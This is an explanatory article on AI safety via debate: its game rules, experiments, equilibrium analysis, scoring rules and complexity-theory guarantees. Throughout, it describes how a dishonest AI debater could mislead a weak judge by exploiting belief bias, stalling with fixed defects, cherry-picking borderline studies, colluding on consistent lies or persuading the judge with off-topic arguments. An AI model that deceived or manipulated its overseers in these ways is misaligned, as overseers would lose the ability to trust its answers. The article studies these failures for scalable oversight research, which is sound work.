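# AI safety via debate when the human judge defines ground truth

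## How a debate is scored and what "correct" can mean

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the debater that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, put the idea forward at OpenAI. It belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. The original judge was a person, but as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe current practice, a weaker AI model may take the judge's place. (The word "debate" also covers an unrelated technique in which several copies of a model discuss a problem and take a vote, with no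 judge at all.)

Developers today train AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and those predictions become the reward. This works as long as the raters can recognise a good output, even if they couldn't produce one. People who can't do a backflip, for example, can still judge whether a simulated robot has done one well. But some answers contain flaws too subtle for any rater to find, and some good outputs look wrong. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that made some moves that looked like mistakes to human experts. Training it on human approval of each move would have steered it away from those moves.

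The rules of Go settle who won, but many of the tasks people now want from AI have no such rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes tasks that are too fuzzy to score without human judgment and whose outputs are too complex for even an expert to judge directly. Raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will reward whatever sounds true. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that the reassuring evidence so far comes from models that are still below human level in many ways, and that it could stop applying quite suddenly once they no longer are.

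In debate, a second AI system points out flaws in the first one's output. An alleged flaw may not be real, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to answer that reply. With enough rounds, the exchange becomes an argument between two equals in front of a human judge who knows less than either.

### The game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
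2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. Training rewards each debater for its probability of winning. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

The judge follows instructions in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues suggest the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their running example, two agents debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. The judge may have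 felt certain each time, so the judge's confidence is a bad signal for when to stop. The debate should end when the losing side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

The debate follows a single line of argument, so most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali never comes up, and a debater who abandons that line ("Wait, no…Hawaii!") should lose. Irving and colleagues defend this by comparison with Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, far too many for anyone to inspect, yet one game between two strong players is still evidence about which side had the better position. In the same way, a single debate is supposed to be evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments, provided that the debaters are strong enough to pick the lines that matter. Present-day models may not be strong enough. In the same June 2026 interview, Irving said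 that they manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy decays.

The debaters learn through self-play, in which a system practises against a copy of itself. At first both play badly, so a slightly better argument can win. As one improves, the other has to improve too. The method had already produced superhuman players of Go and chess. Using one network for both sides also keeps them evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Self-play takes far more games than people can judge, so Irving and colleagues propose training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the games.

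After training, nobody has to run the debate. The system can stop at step two and give its answer, because the debates in training have already shaped which answers it expects to be able to defend. The scheme depends on the hope that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

Under these rules, neither debater has to lie, since both may choose the true answer. But experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, because they would learn little about whether honesty wins from two honest debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an arrangement closer to the original, in which one model produces an answer and a critic decides whether to agree with it.

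### Consultancy, the usual comparison

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether having an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers while the judge asks questions. A coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the right answer or the wrong one.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used human experts, many of them from New York University's debate team, who had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. The experts could support their arguments with short verified quotations. At the end, the judge stated a probability for each answer and scored log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Before the penalty for length, a judge who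 ends at 50% scores −1, and one who ends at 80% on the right answer scores about −0.32. The score falls sharply when a judge gives a high probability to the wrong answer, so judges do best by reporting their real degree of belief. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argues for one answer. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference disappeared. The researchers suspect this was because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at either arguing or deceiving.

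Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a rater cannot tell whether the only expert advising them is honest. Because a coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer, a judge who trusted every consultant completely would be right exactly half the time, however knowledgeable the consultants were. Kenton and colleagues (2024) therefore warn in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. It also gets weaker as AI gets stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews experiments in which judges agreed more often with more capable consultants and so made more mistakes.

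Double consultancy is a tougher comparison for debate than ordinary consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) uses both. In double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's case. Any advantage debate keeps over double consultancy must come from rebuttal, since the judge hears both sides either way. Ordinary consultancy is still a realistic setup. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge.

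### Three things "correct" can mean

Calculating an accuracy figure like 84% requires knowing the correct answers. Researchers can do this in an experiment because they pick questions with known answers. Michael and colleagues showed their judges the correct answer after each session, but noted that a working debate system might not be able to provide this feedback. Without known answers, it isn't obvious what a "correct" verdict would be.

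Kovařík and Carey use the example of choosing a restaurant for tonight, and suggest measuring an answer's error by how dissatisfied the diner would be there. Suppose the diner is also the judge, and one debater proposes a trattoria while the other proposes a Thai restaurant. After four statements, the diner rules for the trattoria, mostly because the last statement was about how loud the Thai restaurant gets. Neither debater mentioned that the trattoria's kitchen closes early. If the diner had spent a free afternoon going through every menu, review and closing time, and every argument about them, they would have chosen the Thai restaurant.

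The diner can also make a mistake by reasoning correctly from a false belief. After one bad plate of mackerel years ago, they firmly believe that they dislike fish. They weigh the case for the fish restaurant carefully, decide that it doesn't outweigh this belief, and turn down the restaurant where they would have been happiest.

The truth, meaning what holds in the world, is the fish restaurant. The verdict, meaning what this judge rules after this debate, is the trattoria. The judge's considered judgment, meaning what the same judge would conclude after examining every relevant argument without mistakes, is the Thai place. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes a more demanding version of considered judgment, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. It is the answer people would give if they had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think,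 and help in avoiding their own biases. A diner with those advantages might well give up the belief about fish. Irving and Askell are unsure that the idea is well defined for real people.

Training rewards debaters based only on the judge's verdict. For example, in the formal version of the game in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023), if the judge rules for the first debater with probability *p*, the first debater's expected payoff is *p* and the second's is 1 − *p*. Kovařík and Carey define the debate error as the distance between the winning answer and the true one. The designer of a debate wants this error to be small, but the debaters' payoffs depend only on what they said and on the result of any check the judge makes, so an error that affects neither doesn't lower their payoffs.

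A debater that wins because the judge dislikes noise therefore earns the same reward as one that wins by being right. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding honesty directly, by rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest. They rejected the idea because there is no prior definition of honesty to apply, so the two could collude on lies that sound consistent.

Whether debate leads to true answers then depends on the verdict matching the considered judgment and that judgment matching the truth. These matches fail for different reasons. The diner's verdict was wrong because nobody mentioned the closing time, which a competent advocate for the Thai place would have brought up. Better debaters can fix that sort of failure, at least in principle, but they help much less with the fish. If no argument will persuade this judge, a well-trained debater has no reason to propose the fish restaurant,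 so the true answer never enters the debate. Kovařík and Carey allow for debates so biased that an honest debater cannot convince the judge with any number of arguments.

### The image experiment of 2018

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, as Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts, so Irving and colleagues ran the first machine test of debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network they had trained to identify a digit from six of its non-black pixels, picked at random, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time.

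They then froze the judge and let two debaters choose the pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. After declaring their digits, they took turns revealing pixels until each had revealed three. The debater whose digit got the higher score from the judge won. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels in total, the judge's accuracy rose from 48.2% on random pixels to 85.2% in debate.

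The numbers in each pair measure slightly different tasks. The judge on its own had to choose among ten digits, whereas in the debate it only compared two. But the debate was also made harder for the honest debater, because the experimenters tried all nine possible lies for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked. A closer comparison is a variant in which the liar declared nothing in advance and won whenever the judge's best guess among all ten digits was wrong. The honest debater won 74.4% of the time in this variant with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Debate still helped, by 15 and 11.5 points, but a good part of the larger gain in the main experiment came from making the liar declare a digit in advance.

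The judge's mistakes had no obvious pattern when the pixels were random, but in debate they clustered on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. OpenAI's announcement post, *AI safety via debate* (2018), suggests that the rules may have caused this. Debaters could reveal only the strokes of a digit, never the empty background, so an honest debater could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

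A search program picked these debaters' moves without any training, running 10,000 simulated continuations for each pixel with full access to the judge. It found the judge's weak spots but could exploit them only by choosing which true pixels to show. Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two players describe a hidden photograph to a judge, one of them falsely, and each may reveal a single pixel. They played it informally and found that the honest player usually won.

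Debaters that argue in words have far more ways to influence a judge. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 18,978 conversations in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans had picked their issues and prepared in advance. The conversations were not judged debates, so they don't show how much of the effect an opponent would have cancelled. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI that the researchers limited to human speed and message length, which suggests that much of the AI advantage came from delivering a lot of information quickly. Irving and colleagues had proposed short statements in 2018 for a related reason. They thought one short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a judge, and an attempt that needed many would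 give the other debater time to point it out.

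## Why honesty is expected to win, and what that assumes

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they treat this as an empirical hypothesis that could hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing only its own). They also hope that ordinary training methods can find such an equilibrium and stay near it, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as AI trained without safety measures.

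For a lie to lose, four things have to go right:

1. An honest refutation exists, and it fits into the length of the debate.
2. The opponent can find it.
3. The judge recognises it as a refutation.
4. Training leads both debaters to their best strategies.

Even if every bad argument has a refutation, the honest debater may not be able to find it or convince the judge with it. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay from the online forums where AI safety researchers discuss such proposals, asks what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could explain. But an explanation that exists in principle may be too long for the debate, or may need ideas that the judge doesn't have. A liar may also be able to hide a flaw among so many plausible steps that an equally capable opponent can't find it with reasonable effort.

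The judge then has to accept the refutation. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it. Irving and colleagues worried in particular about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A debate follows a single line of argument, so an honest reply may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

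Training could also fail to converge. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, so that when one starts lying again, it wins for a while. Developers can sometimes prevent this by making a system play against older versions of itself, as the first version of AlphaGo did, but this isn't guaranteed to work. Practical systems also don't play perfectly, so the outcome depends on how debaters behave near an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but would not try to mislead anyone, though they admit this is "far from a solid argument."

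### The value of the game

Suppose that training works perfectly. What the debaters then do depends entirely on how the judge would rule. In the shortest possible debate, Alice makes an argument *x*, Bob replies with *y*, and the judge decides. Let *H*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that the judge rules for Alice. Bob has heard *x*, so he picks the reply that makes *H* as small as possible. Alice knows he will do this, so she picks the argument that leaves her best off after his best reply. Her chance of winning is

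*V* = max over *x* of min over *y* of *H*(*x*, *y*).

This number is the value of the game. In a longer debate, each additional turn adds a maximum or a minimum, alternating between the two. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so Alice's chance of winning doesn't depend on which equilibrium training finds.

The formula contains only the judge's verdicts. If a true claim and a false claim had the same table of verdicts, Alice would defend both the same way and win equally often. Truth can affect the result only by affecting *H*, for example because a judge who has been shown a flaw is less likely to rule for the argument that contains it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the formal test of a debate protocol is whether the verdicts lead to right answers: the protocol succeeds if, in every equilibrium, the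 AI that gives the answers is right on almost all the questions it receives.

### A judge with a blind spot

Suppose Alice is defending a false claim *C*, that a certain treatment cures back pain. In the first of her two arguments, *a*1, she misquotes a clinical trial, and anyone who looks can see the flaw. In the second, *a*2, she reports that patients felt much better a month after the treatment. This is true, but people tend to seek treatment when their pain is at its worst, and most of them would have improved anyway. The judge doesn't know about this statistical effect.

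Bob hears Alice's argument and can either check her quotations (*r*1) or object that she has no proper comparison group (*r*2). The table gives Alice's chance of winning.

| | Bob checks quotations (*r*1) | Bob objects to the comparison (*r*2) | Alice's chance after Bob's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misquoted trial (*a*1) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Improved patients (*a*2) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If Alice misquotes the trial, Bob checks the quotation and she wins only 10% of the time. If she talks about the improved patients, Bob's best reply is the correct objection, but it means little to this judge, and Alice still wins 70% of the time. She therefore plays *a*2. Neither debater can do better by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium in which a false claim usually beats an honest opponent who has identified the flaw.

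More training makes the verdicts worse here. An inexperienced Alice who chose between her arguments at random would win 40% of the time against Bob's best replies. As she learns which argument works, that rises to 70%.

Suppose Bob has a third reply that teaches the judge the statistics. He asks the judge to picture a group of people who had equally bad back pain and no treatment, and explains why most of them would also feel better after a month. If this cuts Alice's chance of winning with *a*2 to 0.3, *a*2 is still her best argument, but she now loses 70% of the time. She would then have good reason to give up *C* if the rules let her choose which side to defend.

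Debate can fix a judge's mistake when some reply would lead the judge to correct it and the opponent finds that reply. If Bob had only his original two replies, Alice would keep winning 70% of the time however clever he was. Irving and colleagues raise a very similar case, in which some arguments may combine evidence correctly only if the judge understands probabilistic reasoning. A debater who needs such a method must first convince the judge that it is sound, which might be impossible. Alice could also teach the judge a plausible but wrong lesson in statistics, which might help her win. Irving and colleagues expect the best debaters to try to influence the judge's biases, which helps if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify and hurts otherwise.

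### When the judge reasons well but has little time

Kovařík and Carey studied a judge with almost no weaknesses of this kind. They call a debate ε-truth promoting if the winning answer is within ε of the true one whenever both debaters play equilibrium strategies. To get exact results, they invented a simple game called feature debate, modelled on the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. The world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question is about some quantity that depends on them. Each debater gives an answer and then reveals *N* features of its choice, one per turn, and cannot lie about them. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each possible world is and updates them correctly, except that it ignores why the debaters chose those features. A debater does better the closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate and the further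 away its opponent's is.

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, this debate always produces the correct answer, because either debater alone can reveal every relevant feature. With one more relevant feature, the worst-case error can be as large as possible, and for some questions the average error is one half.

Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this happens. One is that some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all eleven of its parts are sound, and each debater has ten turns. The honest debater reveals ten sound parts, while the other debater talks about irrelevant details such as the paint. Sound parts are very rare, so the judge expects the eleventh to be unsound and concludes that the bridge is unsafe.

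Other questions are unstable. Suppose the question is whether the number of sound parts is odd, and each part has a 50% chance of being sound. The judge can't do better than 50% while any part remains hidden, so both debaters should answer "one half," which is never right. If sound parts are rare instead, the judge doesn't expect to see another and feels confident after every turn, but switches answers whenever a debater reveals another sound part.

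A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a defect that looks fatal but has already been fixed. The honest debater then has to use one or more turns to show that it was fixed. With enough such defects, the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple check: swap the order in which the debaters speak. If optimal debaters can move the judge's final estimate by δ depending on who speaks last, the worst error among their optimal answers is at least δ/2. A large δ is therefore a warning, but a small δ doesn't rule out a large error. In the bridge example, the judge wrongly rejects the bridge whoever speaks last, so δ is zero and the error is as large as it can be.

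Debate does better when each argument is an independent piece of evidence, as with the pros and cons of buying a car. A convenient measure of belief here is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. Independent pieces of evidence then simply add up:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + the *N* strongest points for − the *N* strongest points against.

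The order of speaking no longer matters, and there is a single best answer for both debaters. That answer can still be wrong, because the judge never hears the arguments left when the debate ends. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, one side has three arguments worth 2 each in natural log-odds, and the other has twenty worth 0.5 each. After three turns each, the total is 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, so the judge is about 99% sure that the first side is right. Counting all the evidence gives 6 − 10 = −4, or about 2%. The second side needs thirteen turns to get ahead.

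The error can also become small long before the debaters have said everything. Kovařík and Carey consider debates in which each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature and each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before. After *N* turns per debater, the error is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where *L* is the largest difference that the features could make to the answer. If *L* is 1, the error is at most 1/16 after each debater has had sixteen turns.

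All these results assume that the judge starts with accurate beliefs, and Kovařík and Carey leave the case of inaccurate starting beliefs to future work. The assumption matters because, in the formula for independent evidence, any error in the starting log-odds remains unchanged in the total however long the debate lasts.

### What economists know about interested parties

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, describe an economic result from Milgrom and Roberts (1986) about a decision-maker who relies on reports from parties with a stake in the decision. The parties can withhold facts, but the decision-maker can verify whatever they report. If, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known, then the decision-maker learns the whole truth in the only equilibrium. Debate between a true and a false answer seems to fit this well, since the debater with the true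 answer wants the judge to know it.

Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition doesn't always have this effect. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work. Each company can publish full information about its own drug or publish nothing. If both publish nothing, each sells to 25% of patients, and if both publish, each sells to 34%. If only one publishes, it sells to 20% and the other sells to 40%. Each company therefore does better by publishing nothing, whatever the other does, and the patients learn nothing.

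The problem goes away if each company can also publish information about its rival's drug. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica find that competition cannot reduce the information revealed if each party can reveal as much alone as all of them could together. Debate aims to meet this condition by letting each side attack the other's case. Kovařík and Carey's result for short questions holds for the same reason, since either debater can reveal every relevant feature alone. A limit on the number of turns can make that impossible. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the audience processes all information without effort. This rules out burying a rival's evidence under useless messages, which is roughly what a stalling debater does.

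The case for expecting honesty to win is much weaker when the judge cannot verify anything. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that in a zero-sum debate where messages have no direct effect on payoffs, the error rate a judge can guarantee is the same as with no debate. The guarantee is no worse because the judge can ignore the transcript, and no better because there is an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which the debaters' messages carry no information. This result concerns the worst equilibrium, and better ones may exist. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 2002 result by Battaglini in which two parties with unverifiable messages can reveal everything in equilibrium if the uncertainty has several dimensions. Training would then have to find the informative equilibrium and avoid the babbling one.

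### What the judge should reward

The designer of a debate has some influence over *H* through the judge's instructions. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski (2020) argued that the obvious instruction, to rule for whichever side seems more likely to be right, gives the debaters poor incentives.

Suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the question is about the sum of a long list. The intended strategy is for one debater to state the total and then the total of each half. If the total is false, at least one half-total must be false too, and the opponent can challenge that half. The debaters keep halving the list until they disagree about the sum of two numbers, which the judge can check.

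Early in training, both debaters make many false statements. When one catches the other in a false half-total, the judge learns little about whose overall total is right, so the catch barely improves a debater's chance of winning an honest verdict. Late in training, the debater who answers first has usually taken the correct answer, so the second has to pick another. A judge who knows this may believe the first debater whatever the second shows. A judge who trusts neither has only unverified half-totals and one small sum, which don't settle the question. In all these cases, a debater gains little by splitting the list, and each extra statement gives the opponent something to attack.

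Two stricter rules also have problems. If every statement stands until someone refutes it, the debater who speaks last has the advantage. If the first debater to say something visibly false loses, the safest strategy is to state a total and refuse to explain it.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, answered the next day with a different rule. If nobody challenges a statement, the judge should assume that its author could have defended it in a debate of the remaining length. If someone challenges it, the rest of the debate is about that statement alone and decides the outcome. The judge makes a best guess only when no time is left. Under this rule, a debater who splits the list beats one who refuses to, because unchallenged half-totals count in its favour and false ones invite a challenge. Christiano accepted that the assumption is wrong early in training, when debaters miss each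 other's lies. Even at the end of training, the lack of a challenge shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from making one. He described the basic open research question as how much a judge can infer from that.

Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, defended the honest judge. She argued that the debaters could first learn from human debates and other data about people, so that they depended less on early verdicts. On yes-or-no questions, the designer could also assign the sides in advance, which gives the judge no reason to trust one debater more than the other. abramdemski agreed that this greatly reduced the problem. But with assigned sides, one debater has to defend the false answer, so one can't look for an equilibrium in which both tell the truth and can only ask whether the false side usually loses.

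*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* considers scoring each statement separately. A debater gains one point for a reply that seems to refute the previous statement, and the opponent who made that statement loses two. If the penalty were only one point, a refuted debater could try another false reply without expecting to lose points overall. The reply would gain a point, which the debater would lose if the opponent refuted it and keep if the debate ended first. With a penalty of two, the debater does better to concede, provided that the opponent is likely to expose the lie.

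This scheme assumes that every dishonest argument has a convincing refutation. Rohin Shah replied that honest arguments might also have refutations that are false but convince the judge. If every statement has a convincing refutation, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. The author agreed, but hoped that false refutations would be harder to find during training than true ones.

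A judge may also ignore the instructions. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* describes a hypothetical debate about what 2 + 2 is. Alice says 4. Bob ignores the question and offers a workable plan for preventing a global catastrophe, with a convincing argument that rewarding such answers would be best for the world. A judge who cares about consequences may rule for Bob, because the verdict shapes what the system will say in future. One commenter objected that the judge could use Bob's plan and still rule for Alice. Restricting debaters to yes-or-no answers would remove most of the problem in practice, but it would rule out many of the questions people most want to ask.

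## Human judgment as an oracle in complexity theory

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory it takes to solve them. It precisely describes which questions debate answers correctly if both debaters play perfectly and the judge never makes a mistake.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*³. An exponential algorithm takes something like 2ⁿ steps. For an input of length 100, *n*³ is a million steps, which a laptop can run easily, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ steps, which is too many for any computer.

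The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP contains the problems for which such an algorithm can check a "yes" answer when given a suitable proof. For example, it may be very hard to find a route through 100 cities that is shorter than some limit, but it is easy to add up the length of a proposed route. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. A program can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, though it may need exponential time to explore them all.

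Theorists often study a powerful but untrusted prover that tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim. In debate, the two debaters are provers with opposing claims, and the judge is the verifier.

### What an error-free judge can decide

*AI safety via debate* replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* and analyses how the range of problems *H* can solve grows with the number of statements. With no statements, the judge answers alone and can solve the problems in P. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, in which a model imitates answers that people can already give. With one statement from one AI, the judge can check a proof and so can solve the problems in NP. They compare this to reinforcement learning, in which people only need to recognise a good output.

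With two statements, Alice wins if she has an argument *x* that the judge accepts whatever reply *y* Bob makes:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

where *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". This is the earlier formula for the value of the game, with a judge whose verdicts are always 0 or 1. Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches all of PSPACE. The proof is short, because theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem has a formula of this kind, and the debaters simply take turns filling in its variables.

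The theorem allows the designer to choose a judge to suit the problem, so it gives no guarantee for a judge who is fixed in advance, such as a particular person.

The halving strategy from the earlier debate about a long sum also lets a weak judge count prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She repeatedly halves the range and states how many primes are in each half, and Bob challenges the half with the false count. After three challenges, Alice has to say which of 14 and 15 is prime. She says 15, the judge notices that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses. The judge has only added small numbers and checked one number for primality. Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take about 100 rounds, instead of 2¹⁰⁰ checks.

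The debaters in this theorem have unlimited computing power, and the judge is "limited but free of error". Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it as a reason to hope that people's ability to supervise will not limit AI trained by debate.

### Why the judge has to be a black box

It isn't obvious that this needs two debaters, because Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But his proof turns the whole computation into algebra, which requires an exact description of every step. Nobody can write one for a step like "decide whether this study has a clear methodological flaw."

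*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* models human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. A machine *M* is a plan written in ordinary language, and the oracle *O* supplies human judgment wherever the plan calls for it. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. These instructions are *M*, and *O* judges whether a given study has a clear flaw. The oracle can also stand for other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings. Later protocols, including those in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use the same model.

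A theorem relativises if it remains true when everyone involved has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes Irving and Simon Marshall's 2025 argument that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The 2018 theorem about debate relativises, but Shamir's does not.

Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that rules out efficient single-prover verification for oracle computations in general. Suppose a prover claims that *O* answers "yes" to an odd number of 10,000 questions, and the answers follow no pattern. Lying about any one answer would reverse the result, so a verifier with only one prover would have to ask *O* nearly all 10,000 questions. In a debate, Bob knows which answer Alice lied about and points to it, so the judge has to ask only that question.

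### Doubly-efficient debate

A practical problem with the 2018 theorem is that the honest debater may also need unlimited computing power. It might have to run a simulation for exponentially many steps, or search through every possible solution to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* therefore limits the resources of every participant except the dishonest debater.

A protocol in this framework consists of an honest strategy for Alice, who argues for "yes", an honest strategy for Bob, who argues for "no", and a rule for the judge. It must satisfy completeness and soundness. Completeness means that when the correct answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that when the correct answer is "no" and Bob is honest, the judge rules "yes" with probability at most *s*, whatever Alice does. Here *c* is above one half and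 *s* is below it.

Honest debaters must run in polynomial time, and a dishonest debater must lose more often than not, even with unlimited computation. This formalizes the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge should need much less time than running *M* would take, and should ask *O* only a few questions, ideally a fixed number regardless of the plan's length. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the limits on both the honest debater and the judge.

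The simplest protocol works like the prime-counting debate. Alice states what state the computation is in halfway through, Bob challenges one half, and they repeat this on the challenged half until a single step remains, which the judge checks. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. If *M* takes *T* steps and uses *S* units of memory, the honest debaters need time proportional to *T* log *T* and the judge needs time proportional to *S* log *T*. The judge asks a constant number of questions.

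Cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020, makes the judge's job easier still. Alice writes out a full record of the computation, and Bob names one step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks that step by reading only the entries it depends on, querying *O* if the step calls for human judgment. If Alice's final answer is wrong, then at least one step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and Bob can find it by running *M* himself. If every step is right, Bob has no error to name. The judge's time is proportional to *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of a question to *O*, and no longer depends on how much memory the computation uses.

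The general definition of cross-examination also allows the judge and the debaters to question separate copies of a debater, which cannot coordinate their answers. With a language model, this only requires running the model again without the earlier messages.

Alice can also propose the plan herself, along with a long argument for it. *M* is then the procedure by which people would check the entire argument. If people could in principle verify the plan this way, the debate can verify it with a constant number of human judgments. But this requires that such an argument exist and have polynomial length. A very capable AI might reach a correct conclusion by a computation that has no such human-readable argument, and the theorems don't cover that case.

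During training, the debaters access *O* by predicting what people would say. Only the judge's questions go to real people, so a longer plan takes more computation but no more human time. The theory assumes that these predictions are very accurate on every question, which the paper acknowledges may overstate the debaters' ability. After training, the two models still debate, but without human judges, and developers trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. In the original 2018 scheme, the trained system could give its answer without a debate.

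### When people give different answers

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so the paper also considers a stochastic oracle, which gives random answers, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person.

*AI safety via debate* had already described how a liar could exploit this randomness. Suppose the literature on caffeine contains 40 borderline studies, and half of all raters would exclude any given one. Alice excludes every study that hurts her case and keeps every study that helps it. Each decision is plausible on its own, so Bob can't point to a wrong step. But honest random sampling would produce this exact pattern only once in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) attempts. The 2018 paper left open how a debate could prevent this.

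The stochastic protocol prevents this by not letting Alice make the random choices. She claims that *M* outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3, Bob disputes the claim, and they go through the computation one step at a time.

1. Alice states the probability *p* that the next entry in the record is a 1 ("yes"), given the entries so far.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds them and drops any whole part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
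3. If the result is at most *p*, Alice records a 1. Otherwise she records a 0.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks that *p* is wrong.

If Bob stops the debate at a question of judgment, the judge asks many people that question and compares the share who say "yes" with Alice's *p*. Bob wins if the two numbers differ by more than a small tolerance; otherwise Alice wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the record is the verdict.

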